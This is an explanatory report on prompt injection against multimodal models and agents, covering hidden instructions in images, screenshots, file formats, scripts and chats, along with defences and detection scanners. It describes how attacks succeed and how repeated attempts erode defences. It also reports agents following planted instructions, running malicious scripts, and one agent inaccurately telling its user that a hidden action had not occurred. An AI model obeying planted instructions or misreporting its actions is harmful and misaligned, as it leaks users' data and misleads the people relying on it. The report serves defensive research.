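In two studies from autumn 2026 that compared the same instructions in both forms, models usually followed an instruction less often when it arrived as an image than as text. The difference was large for some models and almost absent for others. Before these studies, security researchers had long regarded image input as one more way to attack a model.

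### How a model receives a picture

A multimodal model accepts pictures, and sometimes sound, as well as text. Its vision encoder divides a picture into small patches and converts them into visual tokens, which the language model processes together with the text tokens in its context window. Developers train these models to read words in pictures because users ask about receipts, charts and scanned letters. As a result, a model can also act on instructions written in a picture.

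*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) compared text with pictures using 21 pairs of harmless but conflicting instructions, such as one asking for French and another for German. When six models received only one instruction, they followed it nearly every time, whether it was text or a picture. When they received a conflicting pair, one as text and the other as a picture, they were between 2 and 300 times more likely to follow the text, depending on the model.

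Zhang and colleagues attribute this preference to training. Developers mainly use written examples to teach models to follow instructions, while pictures usually appear in training as something to describe or answer questions about.

### Attacks through pictures, sounds and screenshots

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. They computed changes to images and recordings that made a model follow an attacker's instruction, without adding words that a person could read. They called the examples proofs of concept. They used simple open-source models, did not try to make the changes imperceptible, and warned that the results might not be fully reproducible.

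*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to computer-use agents, which work from screenshots. In 600 cases, the attacks succeeded 84.5% of the time by the most lenient of three measures, but only 20.3% worked all the way from the screenshot to a change in the agent's environment.

In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed that a model may receive a different picture from the one its user sees. Many AI systems shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. Shrinking combines neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can prepare a picture in which words become legible only at the smaller size. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes an attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent:

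1. The user gave the agent a picture that looked harmless.
2. The software shrank the picture, and instructions appeared in the smaller version. The user had no preview of it.
3. The model followed the instructions and called a tool from Zapier, a service that connects applications.
4. The tool sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an outside email address without asking for confirmation.

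The researchers also got the technique to work on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and several other products. In Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, the screen showed the full-size picture while the model received the smaller one.

Trail of Bits did not report a fix. According to a news summary on AllMind, Google replied that this was not a vulnerability in the default configuration because it depended on a user turning off a safeguard. The dispute is partly about whose defaults count, since the standard configuration for Zapier included the setting that approved every tool call. Google's reply also addresses only the stolen calendar data, not the mismatch between the image the user sees and the one the model receives. Trail of Bits would fix that mismatch by limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or by always showing users what the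 model receives. It puts more weight on requiring confirmation before any sensitive tool call, which would also help against instructions in text.

Two months later, the browser company Brave published a similar finding about a competitor. Perplexity's browser, Comet, lets users take a screenshot of a web page and ask its assistant about it. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, report that words too faint for a person to notice could direct the assistant to misuse its browser tools. Brave had already shown in August 2025 that hidden commands in a page's text could make the same assistant disclose private data. Brave told Perplexity about the screenshot attack on October 1 and published its report on October 21, and its timeline lists no fix. In December, The Decoder reported on Perplexity's work against prompt injection in Comet.

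Chaikin and Sahib suspected that Comet ran text-recognition software on the screenshot and gave the model the resulting text. They couldn't confirm this because Comet isn't open source. If they were right, the instruction in the screenshot reached the model as ordinary text.

Agents that operate a phone or computer from screenshots can't avoid prompt injection by refusing images. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested five phone agents with planted content in screens from ten apps, and all five were vulnerable. Realistic-looking content was no more likely to succeed, so a filter for odd-looking content wouldn't reliably help. The test covered only the agent's first wrong action, not any harm that might follow.

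Warning the agent may not help much. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), an undefended agent tried to follow the planted instruction in 98.8% of runs on one set of attacks and completed the harmful action in 35.1%. With three warnings added to its prompt, the agent still tried in at least 97.1% of runs and completed the action at least as often.

### The same command as text and as a picture

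In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) directly compared injections in text and images, a comparison missing from the attacks above. They used 191 English sources, each with a question and reference answers: 80 on research papers, 69 on documents from various fields, and 42 that required combining facts from several passages. They planted a command in each source and gave the source to six models, once as text and once as page images, keeping the question, the facts and the wording of the command the same. The system prompt told the models to treat the source as untrusted.

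The commands requested three different effects:

- **Append:** answer the question, then add a marker on a new line.
- **Format:** put the marker and the answer together on one line.
- **Replace:** give a fixed phrase instead of the answer.

The first is close to what the parking note asks for, since the user still gets a correct answer with something added. The third takes the answer away. Results for four of the models, with the attack success rate for text first and for page images second, were:

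| Model | Append | Format | Replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 77.95% → 0% | 72.12% → 0% | 29.53% → 1.12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 93.97% → 47.27% | 97.85% → 59.79% | 30.57% → 0.24% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.78% → 5.01% | 71.72% → 11.35% | 98.73% → 77.96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.46% → 0% | 5.11% → 0% | 0.93% → 0% |

The other two models, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, followed 62% to 89% of the append and format commands in text. With page images, neither followed more than 7% of the commands for any of the three effects.

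Models followed injected commands less often in images than in text in all 18 comparisons, but the rates for images varied widely. Qwen still replaced its answer in 77.96% of cases with images, though it would have looked fairly safe if tested only with the append command. Gemini almost never replaced its answer because of an image, but it added the marker nearly half the time. The choice of model could also matter more than the choice between text and images, since Haiku followed fewer append and format commands in plain text than Gemini did in images.

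All six are small or inexpensive models, and the planted commands changed only the wording of an answer. The study therefore can't show how often a leading model would send a file or delete a record because of a command planted in an image.

### Reading a command without following it

The models might have ignored the commands in pictures because they couldn't read them. To check, Liu, Xu and colleagues asked three models to copy out the passage containing the command in each of 90 of the sources. In a separate test, the models had to identify the effect the command requested and the exact marker or phrase.

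When the append command was in a picture, Gemini copied the passage correctly in 91% of cases and identified the request in 91%, but followed it in only 38%. GPT-5-nano copied the passage correctly in 52% of cases, identified the request in 64%, and never followed it. So in many cases these models could read the command but answered the user's question without obeying it.

In another test, the researchers used text recognition, as Comet may have done, to convert the page images back into text. They gave the result, errors included, to Qwen, which followed 41.8% of the append and format commands, compared with 1.1% from the images and 71.0% from the original text. Misreading can't account for most of the gap between images and original text, because Qwen followed the garbled text far more often than the images it came from. A product that runs text recognition on every picture before the model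 sees it may therefore lose most of the protection that images offer.

The user's permission also mattered. When the user allowed the operation requested in the source, Gemini carried it out every time, whether the request was in text or an image. GPT-5-nano did so nearly every time from text but much less often from images, so difficulty reading or carrying out commands in images may explain part of its low rate.

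Because Qwen's internals can be inspected, the researchers could also look for where the model stored the command. They blocked the rest of the model from using the tokens at the command's location. Commands in text then stopped working completely. For commands in images, the success rate fell only from 53.1% to 46.9% for the append command and from 79.2% to 76.0% for the format command. Both rates dropped to zero when the researchers blocked the entire page containing the command.

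The likely reason is that the vision encoder mixes information from across a page, so other visual tokens also contained the command. This is a problem for any defence that finds a suspicious region and hides its tokens from the model. Such a defence would have to remove the words from the image before the encoder processes the page.

### How much the protection depends on presentation

Qwen's low rates in the main comparison resulted partly from how the researchers presented the commands. Larger type and higher-resolution pages each raised its success rate for replacement by more than 25 percentage points. Repeating the format command raised that rate by 24 points but made little difference to the append command. With different wording and placement, Qwen went from never appending the marker on the 90 sources to appending it correctly more than half the time.

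Making pages harder to read reduces the risk, but it also makes the model worse at answering ordinary questions. At the coarsest setting, Qwen's score for how closely its words match the reference answers to these questions fell from 48.7 to 42.2.

Even at the normal setting, some models lost accuracy on harder questions. On the original questions, all six models' scores with images were 93% to 102% of their scores with text. The harder questions, one for each source, required combining two pieces of evidence. On these, Qwen's score fell from 59.2 with text to 36.7 with images, and GPT-5-nano's fell from 86.7 to 77.5. DeepSeek lost about 3%, while Haiku, Gemini and GLM lost nothing. A company that tested only simple questions could miss a serious loss in quality.

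Repeated attempts weakened the protection further. Liu, Xu and colleagues prepared 16 versions of each command, ranked them on 30 sources, and tried up to eight of the best on another 60. They counted an attack on a source as successful if any version worked. With one attempt, Qwen appended the marker 37 percentage points less often when the command was in an image than when it was in text. After eight attempts, the gap was 3 points, and the format command had worked on every source, both as an image and as text.

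Gemini's gaps for append and format largely closed as well, although images still protected it from replacement. GPT-5-nano's gaps remained significant for all three effects, regardless of the number of attempts. The single-attempt table therefore overstates how much images protect Qwen and Gemini from an attacker who can send several emails.

### Turning untrusted text into pictures on purpose

Zhang and colleagues proposed a defence called Pictionary, which uses the models' preference for text. The harness draws untrusted text as black letters on a white background and gives the model the picture instead, without trying to detect or delete anything. The user's request, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions remain text. Since the harness usually can't tell which material an attacker controls, Pictionary converts the output of every tool.

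The researchers tested ten models on two benchmarks. In DirectInject, the planted text is meant to make the model call an unrelated tool while it answers questions about a document. AgentDojo simulates agents doing banking, office, travel and messaging tasks. With a fixed set of seven attacks, Pictionary never increased the attacks' success rate. On DirectInject, the rate fell from 75.0% to zero for GPT-5.4 mini but only from 100% to 64.3% for Grok 4.3.

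Fixed attacks can make a defence look better than it is, so Zhang and colleagues also used two automated methods that searched for attacks against the models, including some designed specifically for pictures. Seven human experts spent another 144 hours looking for ways through. The researchers pooled everything that these efforts produced and tried the whole collection on AgentDojo's banking tasks. A case counted as a success for the attacker if any attack in the pool worked:

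| Model | Untrusted content as text | As a picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |

The benefit was greatest for models that were easy to attack through text. For GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the set was so small that the improvement amounts to about one case each. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite remained almost completely exposed. The researchers had told Haiku not to ask for clarification. With its default instructions, it often held back from unclear financial actions, so its normal risk from text may be lower than 97.6%.

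These results support using Pictionary as an extra layer of defence. They don't justify giving an agent access to a bank account on the assumption that attackers can't instruct it through pictures, since attacks succeeded against every model in the table.

The defence can also make agents worse at their tasks. Success on a customer-service benchmark fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points across three models. On programming tasks, Kimi-K2.6 still solved 65%, but GPT-5.4 mini dropped from 66% to 56% and Haiku 4.5 from 66% to 57%. To edit a file, the agent often has to reproduce a line of code exactly, and one misread character makes the edit fail. The share of Haiku's edits that failed because the line didn't match rose from 0.8% to 37.4%, although it could try again.

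Some models also dropped or repeated digits when copying long account numbers from pictures, which could be worse than a failed edit if nobody notices. Pictures use more tokens than most of the text they replace, and the cost per task rose by about 26% to 55%.

Pictionary's protection could weaken as developers change how they train models. When Zhang and colleagues trained three open models to follow harmless instructions in images, attacks through images succeeded 13 to 19 percentage points more often, even though the training data contained no attacks. Developers who train agents to operate computers from screenshots might unintentionally cause the same change.

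Training models to follow instructions seems to explain only part of the gap. In all four models tested before and after this training, it raised susceptibility to text more than to pictures. But one of them, InternVL3.5-38B, was already far more susceptible to text (50.0%) than to pictures (2.4%) before the training.

Pictionary doesn't help when the untrusted content is already a picture, such as a scanned letter or an agent's view of the screen. It also draws whatever text it receives, so if an extractor picks up hidden text from a PDF, that text will appear in the picture.

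A .png from a stranger is riskier than a picture that Pictionary draws, because the stranger controls the type size, layout and pixels, whereas the defender using Pictionary applies one plain style to everything. A company that receives a stranger's file can't assume that attacks will succeed as rarely as they did with the researchers' own pictures.

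## Does the file format still predict the risk?

If the old ranking of file types held for agents, planted instructions would rarely work in text and Markdown files, more often in Office documents, and most often in programs. Three studies from 2026 allow a fairly direct test, because each attacked the same agents through several formats or channels.

### Sixteen channels in one agent

The largest comparison comes from Zhuque Lab, a security team at the Chinese technology company Tencent. In August 2026, Ying, Wu and colleagues ran 14,560 tests on DeepSeek Harness, an open-source framework for building agents, using the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash (*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*).

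The researchers delivered instructions through 16 channels, or kinds of content, such as log files, web pages and skill files. In text mode, the agent received a plain-text imitation of the content. In file mode, the test software built a real file in the right format and extracted its text for the agent. The researchers tried 35 goals in 13 wordings each, for a total of 455 runs per channel in each mode. The tools for sending email, running commands and moving money were simulations that only recorded what the agent tried to do.

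These are the attack success rates for nine of the channels, according to a fixed set of scoring rules:

| Channel | As text | As a file |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 1.8% | 2.9% |
| Log file | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Spreadsheet | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Web page | 5.1% | 4.4% |
| Document | 5.5% | 7.3% |
| PDF metadata (fields such as title and author) | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| Chat message | 9.5% | 1.3% |
| Skill file | 14.3% | 16.0% |
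| Hidden Unicode (characters that people can't see) | 0.0% | 25.5% |

The results give at most faint support to the old ranking. Markdown and log files come near the bottom and documents a little higher, but most of the gaps are small. Markdown's two rates amount to 8 and 13 successes in 455 runs, a difference that could easily be chance. The order also changes with the mode. Chat messages had the second-highest rate of all 16 channels as text and the lowest as files. Apart from skill files and hidden Unicode, every channel had a rate between 1.3% and 9.5%.

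The two outliers, skill files and hidden Unicode, are not file formats in the ordinary sense. A skill file is normally Markdown, but an agent loads it to follow its instructions, and injections in skill files succeeded five to eight times as often as those in other Markdown. Hidden Unicode is a way to conceal text in many formats. Ying and colleagues think it failed in text mode because a plain-text imitation can lose the parsing behaviour that determines whether the instruction reaches the model.

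Hidden Unicode also accounts for the overall difference between the modes. Attacks succeeded in 6.2% of runs with files and 5.1% with text. Without that channel, the averages would be 4.9% for files and 5.4% for text.

The wording of an instruction mattered about as much as its channel. In text mode, the 13 wordings had success rates from 0.2% to 16.6%, compared with 5.5% for the plain version. All of these results come from one model in one configuration, and Ying and colleagues say the percentages describe only that set-up.

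### Nine formats with five tasks each

*APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, October 2026) appears to offer a clearer ranking. The benchmark gives agents 15 tasks from investment banking, law and management consulting. The agent has to find the relevant material itself in a shared workspace with 115 to 328 files, plus email, a calendar and chat. Because it may never open the item containing the planted instruction, the researchers recorded both whether it saw the instruction and whether it followed it.

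They compared nine formats using Gemini 3.6 Flash, with five tasks for each:

| Format | Followed the instruction | Saw the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | 20% | 60% |
| Markdown | 20% | 100% |
| Plain text | 40% | 80% |
| PDF | 40% | 80% |
| Word | 40% | 100% |
| Excel | 40% | 60% |
| Email | 60% | 100% |
| Calendar event | 60% | 100% |
| Chat message | 80% | 100% |

The 20% and 40% figures each come from only five tasks, so they differ by a single task. That is weak evidence that Markdown is half as risky as plain text, or that chat is twice as risky as Word.

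A confidence interval shows how little such numbers establish. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The usual textbook formula assumes a large sample. For one success in five, it gives a range from −15% to 55%, although a success rate can't be negative. For small tests of language models, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also favours for yes-or-no results. Where p is the observed rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the Wilson interval is:

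(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

- **One success in five:** (0.584 ± 0.520) ÷ 1.768, or 4% to 62%.
- **Two successes in five:** (0.784 ± 0.576) ÷ 1.768, or 12% to 77%.

The two ranges mostly overlap, so the test can't show that HTML and Markdown are less risky than the other file formats. Even the range for chat, 38% to 96%, overlaps with Markdown's. If chat and Markdown were equally risky and five of their ten attacks worked, a split at least as uneven as four to one would still happen about a fifth of the time.

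In the pooled results, the attacks worked in 10 of 30 tasks with files (interval 19% to 51%) and 10 of 15 with email, calendar and chat (42% to 85%). This is weak evidence that messages are riskier than files. But Yang and colleagues planted the instructions differently in the two groups, so the channel may not be the cause.

The choice of model made a much clearer difference. Across all 180 attacks, including those that used scripts, success rates for the 12 models in APEX-Harm ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5 to 58% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, with an average of 41%.

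Gemini 3.6 Flash followed instructions planted in documents and messages in 15 of 30 runs. With the same settings, the instructions reached Gemini 3.8 Flash in all 30 runs, but it never followed them. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra didn't follow any either, although at least 80% of the instructions reached them. Zero successes in 30 runs is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%, and Yang and colleagues ran each case only once. Even so, this test suggests that a company could reduce its risk more by changing models than by banning any one of the nine formats.

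### What the attacker asks for

In the Tencent test, the attacker's goal affected the result far more than the choice between most file types. Three of the 35 goals were only to make the agent reply with a certain string. The other 32 required an action, such as sending an email or transferring money. Under a second scoring method, where a language model judged the full record of each run, the three reply goals succeeded in 35.7% of runs and the action goals in 2.5%. The reply goals accounted for less than 9% of the runs but more than half of the successes.

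The scoring explains part of the gap. An output-only goal is met when the agent produces the right string. An action goal has more ways to fail, because the agent has to choose the right tool and fill in the expected details, such as the attacker's address or account number. Sending an email to the wrong person counts as partial success at most.

Models also seem warier of actions that look dangerous. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. An attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and met the contest's conditions for concealing it. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model.

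APEX-Harm shows that the number of steps is only part of the explanation. Some of its planted instructions were to send information outside the company by email, chat or a web link. Others were to leave it in a shared folder or calendar that an unauthorised colleague could read. Both kinds require a tool call. When the instructions were in documents and messages, DeepSeek V4 Flash saw all of them but followed 1 of the 14 external ones and 15 of the 16 internal ones. In one run, its recorded reasoning described writing a client code to the shared folder as a harmless file operation. Kao and colleagues had found a similar pattern with README files, where an agent often copied or uploaded private data but rarely emailed it.

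An instruction is also more likely to work if its goal resembles the user's own task. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a workshop announcement based on some notes. A planted instruction could make the assistant print an unrelated word instead of the announcement, or change the starting time from 10 a.m. to 11 a.m. The second instruction is harder to notice because the user still gets an announcement.

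Gong and colleagues tested seven models with up to three attacks on each task. On language tasks such as answering questions, attacks aimed at a plausible wrong answer succeeded 9 to 36 percentage points more often than attacks with a fixed, unrelated goal. Against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers trained to resist prompt injection, attacks with unrelated goals succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and attacks aimed at plausible errors succeeded on 36.7%.

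*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) reports a similar pattern for industrial documents. Attacks meant to falsify the output worked most often, and attempts to override the task worked least often, at 47.7%.

These differences make it hard to compare formats across studies. If one study plants a request for an extra word in a PDF and another plants a request for a bank transfer in a text file, the PDF will probably look more dangerous even if format has no effect. The low rates for Markdown and log files in the Tencent test come mostly from goals that required an action, so they are weak evidence on whether a text file could distort a summary.

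### Programs still belong at the top

The old ranking was right about programs. In three sets of APEX-Harm tests, the user asked the agent to run a particular script without knowing that an attacker had supplied or replaced it. Across the 12 models, these attacks succeeded in an average of 84%, 81% and 73% of runs, compared with 23% for instructions planted in documents and messages. GPT-6 Astra, which followed none of the planted instructions, carried out the attack in at least 80% of runs in each set of script tests.

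A model can decline to follow a harmful sentence at any point before it acts. With a script, it has to decide before the program starts, because the program then carries out its own instructions without consulting the model. Several agents checked too late:

- Claude Opus 5 sent the command to run a compiled script in the same message as the command to inspect it. It recognised the danger only after the script had downloaded and run another program.
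- Claude Sonnet 5 ran a script, read its code later and told the user that it had not carried out the hidden part. The script had already forwarded an email containing a one-time password.
- GPT-6 Astra tried to read a compiled program as text, got an error and ran it anyway.

Yang and colleagues also compared scripts supplied as Python source code (plain text), compiled Python and native Linux programs. They tested five models on three kinds of attack, and in all 15 combinations the attack success rate was lowest, or tied for lowest, with source code. For example, when the user requested a general-purpose script that the attacker had provided, the attack on Kimi K3 worked in 40% of runs with source code, 80% with compiled Python and 100% with a native program. Each percentage comes from only five runs, so the consistent direction across the 15 combinations is stronger evidence than any single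 gap.

This is probably because an agent can read source code and refuse to run it, whereas inspecting a compiled program takes specialised tools. Being readable made the script safer, even though readability also lets an agent act on ordinary prose. Claude Opus 5 was a partial exception, because it checked an unfamiliar native program more carefully than compiled Python.

The file type doesn't account for all the danger, though. When a planted text file told the agent to run the script and the user had not mentioned it, the average success rate was 29%, not much higher than the 23% for instructions in documents and messages. The user's request therefore seems to explain much of the jump to 73% or more.

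The text file also contributed to the attack's success. In a separate comparison with 15 runs per condition, the attack worked on GPT-5.6 Terra in 60% of runs with both the text file and the script, and in 7% with the script alone. The rates for Kimi K3 were 27% and 7%, while DeepSeek V4 Flash never ran the script in either condition. An extension list that blocked the script and allowed the .txt file would have stopped these attacks, but it would have wrongly treated the text file as harmless.

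### Has the ranking collapsed?

"Collapse" fairly describes what has happened to the bottom of the ranking. Plain text ranked as safe because opening it could not delete data, send it anywhere or start another program. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested whether plain text could do these things through OpenClaw, the open-source agent whose skills attackers targeted on ClawHub. The five attack goals were to steal files related to a cryptocurrency wallet, turn off the computer's firewall, run an outside script, forward a summary of private email and transfer cryptocurrency.

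Researchers put attack instructions in a .txt to-do list and asked the agent to complete the items in order. Across 50 cases per model, the attacks worked 50% of the time on GLM-5, 34% on GPT-5.3-Codex, 30% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12% on Kimi K2.5 and never on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers owned the accounts and wallet, but the agent used real email, a real virtual machine and a wallet with a small balance. Without an agent, the instructions in the .txt file could not have affected the computer.

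The file format arguably still predicts some of the risk. Some models resisted every attack in a given set, and in the Tencent test the agent explicitly refused in 68.4% of runs. A malicious program works more reliably than an injected prompt once it starts, so a company that can check only some of its incoming files should still start with programs. Conventional malware also remains common, and dropping the extension lists would let in attacks that they now stop with little effort.

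These points support keeping programs at the top of the risk ranking, but they don't justify treating other formats as safe. When Chrome ranks a file type as low-risk, it tends to skip both the warning and the Safe Browsing check, which makes sense only if the contents can't cause harm. Even a small chance of harm is a reason to keep the check, especially when an agent reads thousands of files and the attacker can try again.

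The studies also don't provide a new ranking for the formats below programs. Attacks through chat messages succeeded in 1.3% or 9.5% of runs in the Tencent test, depending on the mode, and in four of five tasks in APEX-Harm. In LivePI, attacks through group chats worked every time. The systems, models and goals all differed, so an organisation can't apply one study's rate for a format to its own agent.

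### What the format still decides

The format affects how easily an attacker can hide an instruction from people. Web pages make this easy. In January 2026, Khodayari and colleagues revisited the pages where their web survey had found instructions planted in ordinary page elements. Of these instructions, 2,939 were still in place, and visitors could see only 236 (8%). PDFs and Office files also have many places to hide text, while a .txt file has few apart from invisible characters.

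Ranking formats by how many places they have to hide an instruction would predict whether a person might notice it, not whether an agent would follow it. Plain text would again rank near the bottom, but its visibility offers limited protection if nobody looks at the file before the agent does.

Format also affects what survives extraction. In the Tencent test, the success rate of hidden Unicode rose from zero to 25.5% when the researchers used real files. OpenAI's interface drops pictures from Word files, along with any instructions in them. *CrackedPDFs* (2026), which reviews research on hidden prompts in PDFs and web pages, also points to the ingestion layer, the software that prepares a file for the model. Li's Office files misled some assistants but not others, so the effect depends on the product. An organisation will therefore learn more by testing each format with the extractor it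 uses than by looking up the file extension.

The format or channel can also affect how much authority the agent gives the text. In LivePI, the to-do list, emails and an online tutorial carried attacks with the same goals in the same ten styles, and OpenClaw passed all three to the model as tool output. Email attacks succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model, and the tutorial's attacks worked only on Gemini 3.1 Pro, in 20% of cases. Attacks in group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, however, worked in all 15 cases on each of the five models.

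Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban found that OpenClaw's code gave messages from anyone in the group the same role marker as messages from the agent's owner. They consider this a main cause of the failures. They did not repeat the test with a different marker, and the chat attacks addressed the agent directly without using the ten styles, so the experiment doesn't isolate the marker's effect. The shared marker is still a more plausible explanation than the format, since chat messages and to-do lists are both plain text.

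In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), several of them from Microsoft's Security Response Center, propose nine dimensions along which prompt injections differ. File type is not among them. To be included, a dimension had to make a material difference to how well defences work. The nine include whether the system trusts the source, whether the user can see the instruction, how the instruction relates to the user's task, and whether it aims to change the agent's choice of actions or only the content of its output.

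Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that includes an instruction to send a completed report to a certain address. The agent should treat the instruction as part of the content if the user wants a summary, but should send the report if the user has told it to follow the document's instructions. The file could be a .txt, .docx or .pdf in either case.

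## Can scanners find harmful instructions in files?

Scanners can find many planted instructions, particularly those an attacker has hidden from view or copied from a known example. But their accuracy varies widely between tests, and many scanners flag harmless text.

### What a scanner would have to recognise

A scanner can easily find a macro because macros follow the fixed syntax of a programming language, though it is harder to tell whether the macro is malicious. An instruction to an agent can be any sentence. "Send the completed form to this address," for example, appears in many ordinary documents. It does harm only if the wrong person wrote it and the agent has something private to send, and a scanner can't determine either from the sentence alone.

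OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares finding harmful instructions to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It finds that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people, and that filters don't usually catch them.

Scanner developers tackle narrower questions, such as whether a text contains instructions addressed to a model or whether a file contains text that a human reader can't see. A scanner can classify the extracted text, compare it with the visible page, or monitor signals inside the model while it processes the file.

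### A test with 29,322 PDFs

*CrackedPDFs*, a benchmark from July 2026, tests whether detectors can find hidden instructions in PDFs. The researchers generated 4,983 one-page documents, such as memos, invoices and course handouts, and made several versions of them. The full set has 9,774 files with a hidden instruction and 19,548 harmless files. The harmless files include matched controls, versions of the same documents without a planted instruction, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising a type of document.

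The researchers' main detector combined the extracted text with information about how the PDF places and draws that text. They tested it on 2,919 files, none of which shared a base document with the training files. It caught 971 of the 973 files with hidden instructions and raised false alarms on 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. Three measures summarise this result:

- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches: 971 ÷ 973, or 0.998.
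- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: 971 ÷ (971 + 78), or 0.926.
- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.960.

F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. A detector that flagged every file in this test would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.5.

Prompt Guard, a classifier from Meta, did much worse. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes it as a filter with 86 million parameters that looks for both indirect injections and users' own attempts to override a model's safety rules. In the PDF test it received only the extracted text, which no longer contained the evidence that the instructions were hidden. Its recall was 0.252 and its F1 was 0.390, which together imply a precision of about 0.86. Most of its alarms were correct, but it missed about three quarters of the attacks.

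Another text-only model, which weighted words by how often they appeared, got a perfect score. The researchers didn't trust this result because the terms the model relied on most included artificial phrases that a real attacker wouldn't use. Some of these were fixed markers that they had put around the planted text to check their files. The researchers had removed the markers from the text that the combined detector received.

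The combined detector correctly classified 95.9% of the files in the 973 pairs of injected files and matched controls. This implies that it flagged about 8% of the controls, and that nearly all of its 78 false alarms were on controls rather than on other harmless files. It still scored the injected file higher than its control in every pair.

The researchers don't claim that the detector would work this well on real documents. All the PDFs were synthetic, a single known program planted the instructions, and the test included no scanned pages or attackers who adapted to the detector. Even within the benchmark, the detector had trouble with some unfamiliar ways of hiding text. When the researchers left one family of methods out of the training data, the detector ranked the injected file above its control in only 42.4% of pairs, worse than chance.

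### Why a good score may not carry over

Detectors can also learn shortcuts from real data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained detectors on 18 collections of harmless and malicious prompts and measured their AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text (0.5 is chance). When the training and test examples came from the same collections, as is usual, one detector's AUROC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested the detector on collections it had not been trained on.

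Many of the collections were entirely harmless or entirely malicious, so a detector could often get the right answer by recognising the collection. A separate classifier identified the source collection with 96.6% accuracy.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested 15 detectors on the kind of text agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries and bank records. To get samples certain to be harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks without any attack. Only the smaller version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of these samples, while another detector flagged over 90% of those from one benchmark. The detector PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message saying that a password had been updated.

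Liu then added planted instructions and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless samples. The share of attacks caught depended heavily on the benchmark:

| Detector | AgentDojo (office, travel, banking and chat tools) | τ-bench (customer-service records) | BIPIA (emails, tables and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
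| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard's developers had trained it on 1,116 examples from BIPIA, which explains its high score on that benchmark. Liu found no overlap between the benchmarks and the part of the Horizon-Labs training data that could be checked, but the training data did include instructions planted in documents and tool output. Detectors seem to work best on text that resembles their training examples in form, so a company has to test them on the text its own agent receives.

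File formatting can cause false alarms too. PIGuard flagged 24.6% of harmless README excerpts, many of them full of tables, badges and links. After Liu removed the markup, PIGuard flagged 5.6%.

Scanners have more trouble with text that legitimately tells people what to do. In a test reported in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026), the original Prompt Guard caught 90% of attacks but also flagged 69% of harmless texts, including documentation and how-to guides. It didn't have the user's question, so it couldn't tell whether an instruction was relevant to the task.

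Better training examples can reduce a scanner's false alarms. In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) started with a detector that flagged 65.2% of harmless texts chosen for their suspicious-looking words. Adding similar texts to its training data cut this to 0.6%, while its F1 score on the BIPIA benchmark fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. But when they built a fuller system and set it to raise few false alarms, it caught just 2.3% of the attacks in an unfamiliar collection from NVIDIA.

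### Comparing the page with the extracted text

A text classifier can't tell whether a reader would see the instruction it has found. An article about prompt injection might quote several attacks in plain view, and a text-only scanner could flag it for that reason. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a tool that checks PDFs and web pages for text that is both suspicious and hidden:

1. The tool extracts the text in small blocks and looks for passages similar to a list of phrases common in planted instructions.
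2. If it finds one, it makes a picture of the part of the page that the block occupies.
3. It runs text recognition on the picture.
4. It compares the two versions and raises an alarm if suspicious words from the extracted text are missing from the picture.

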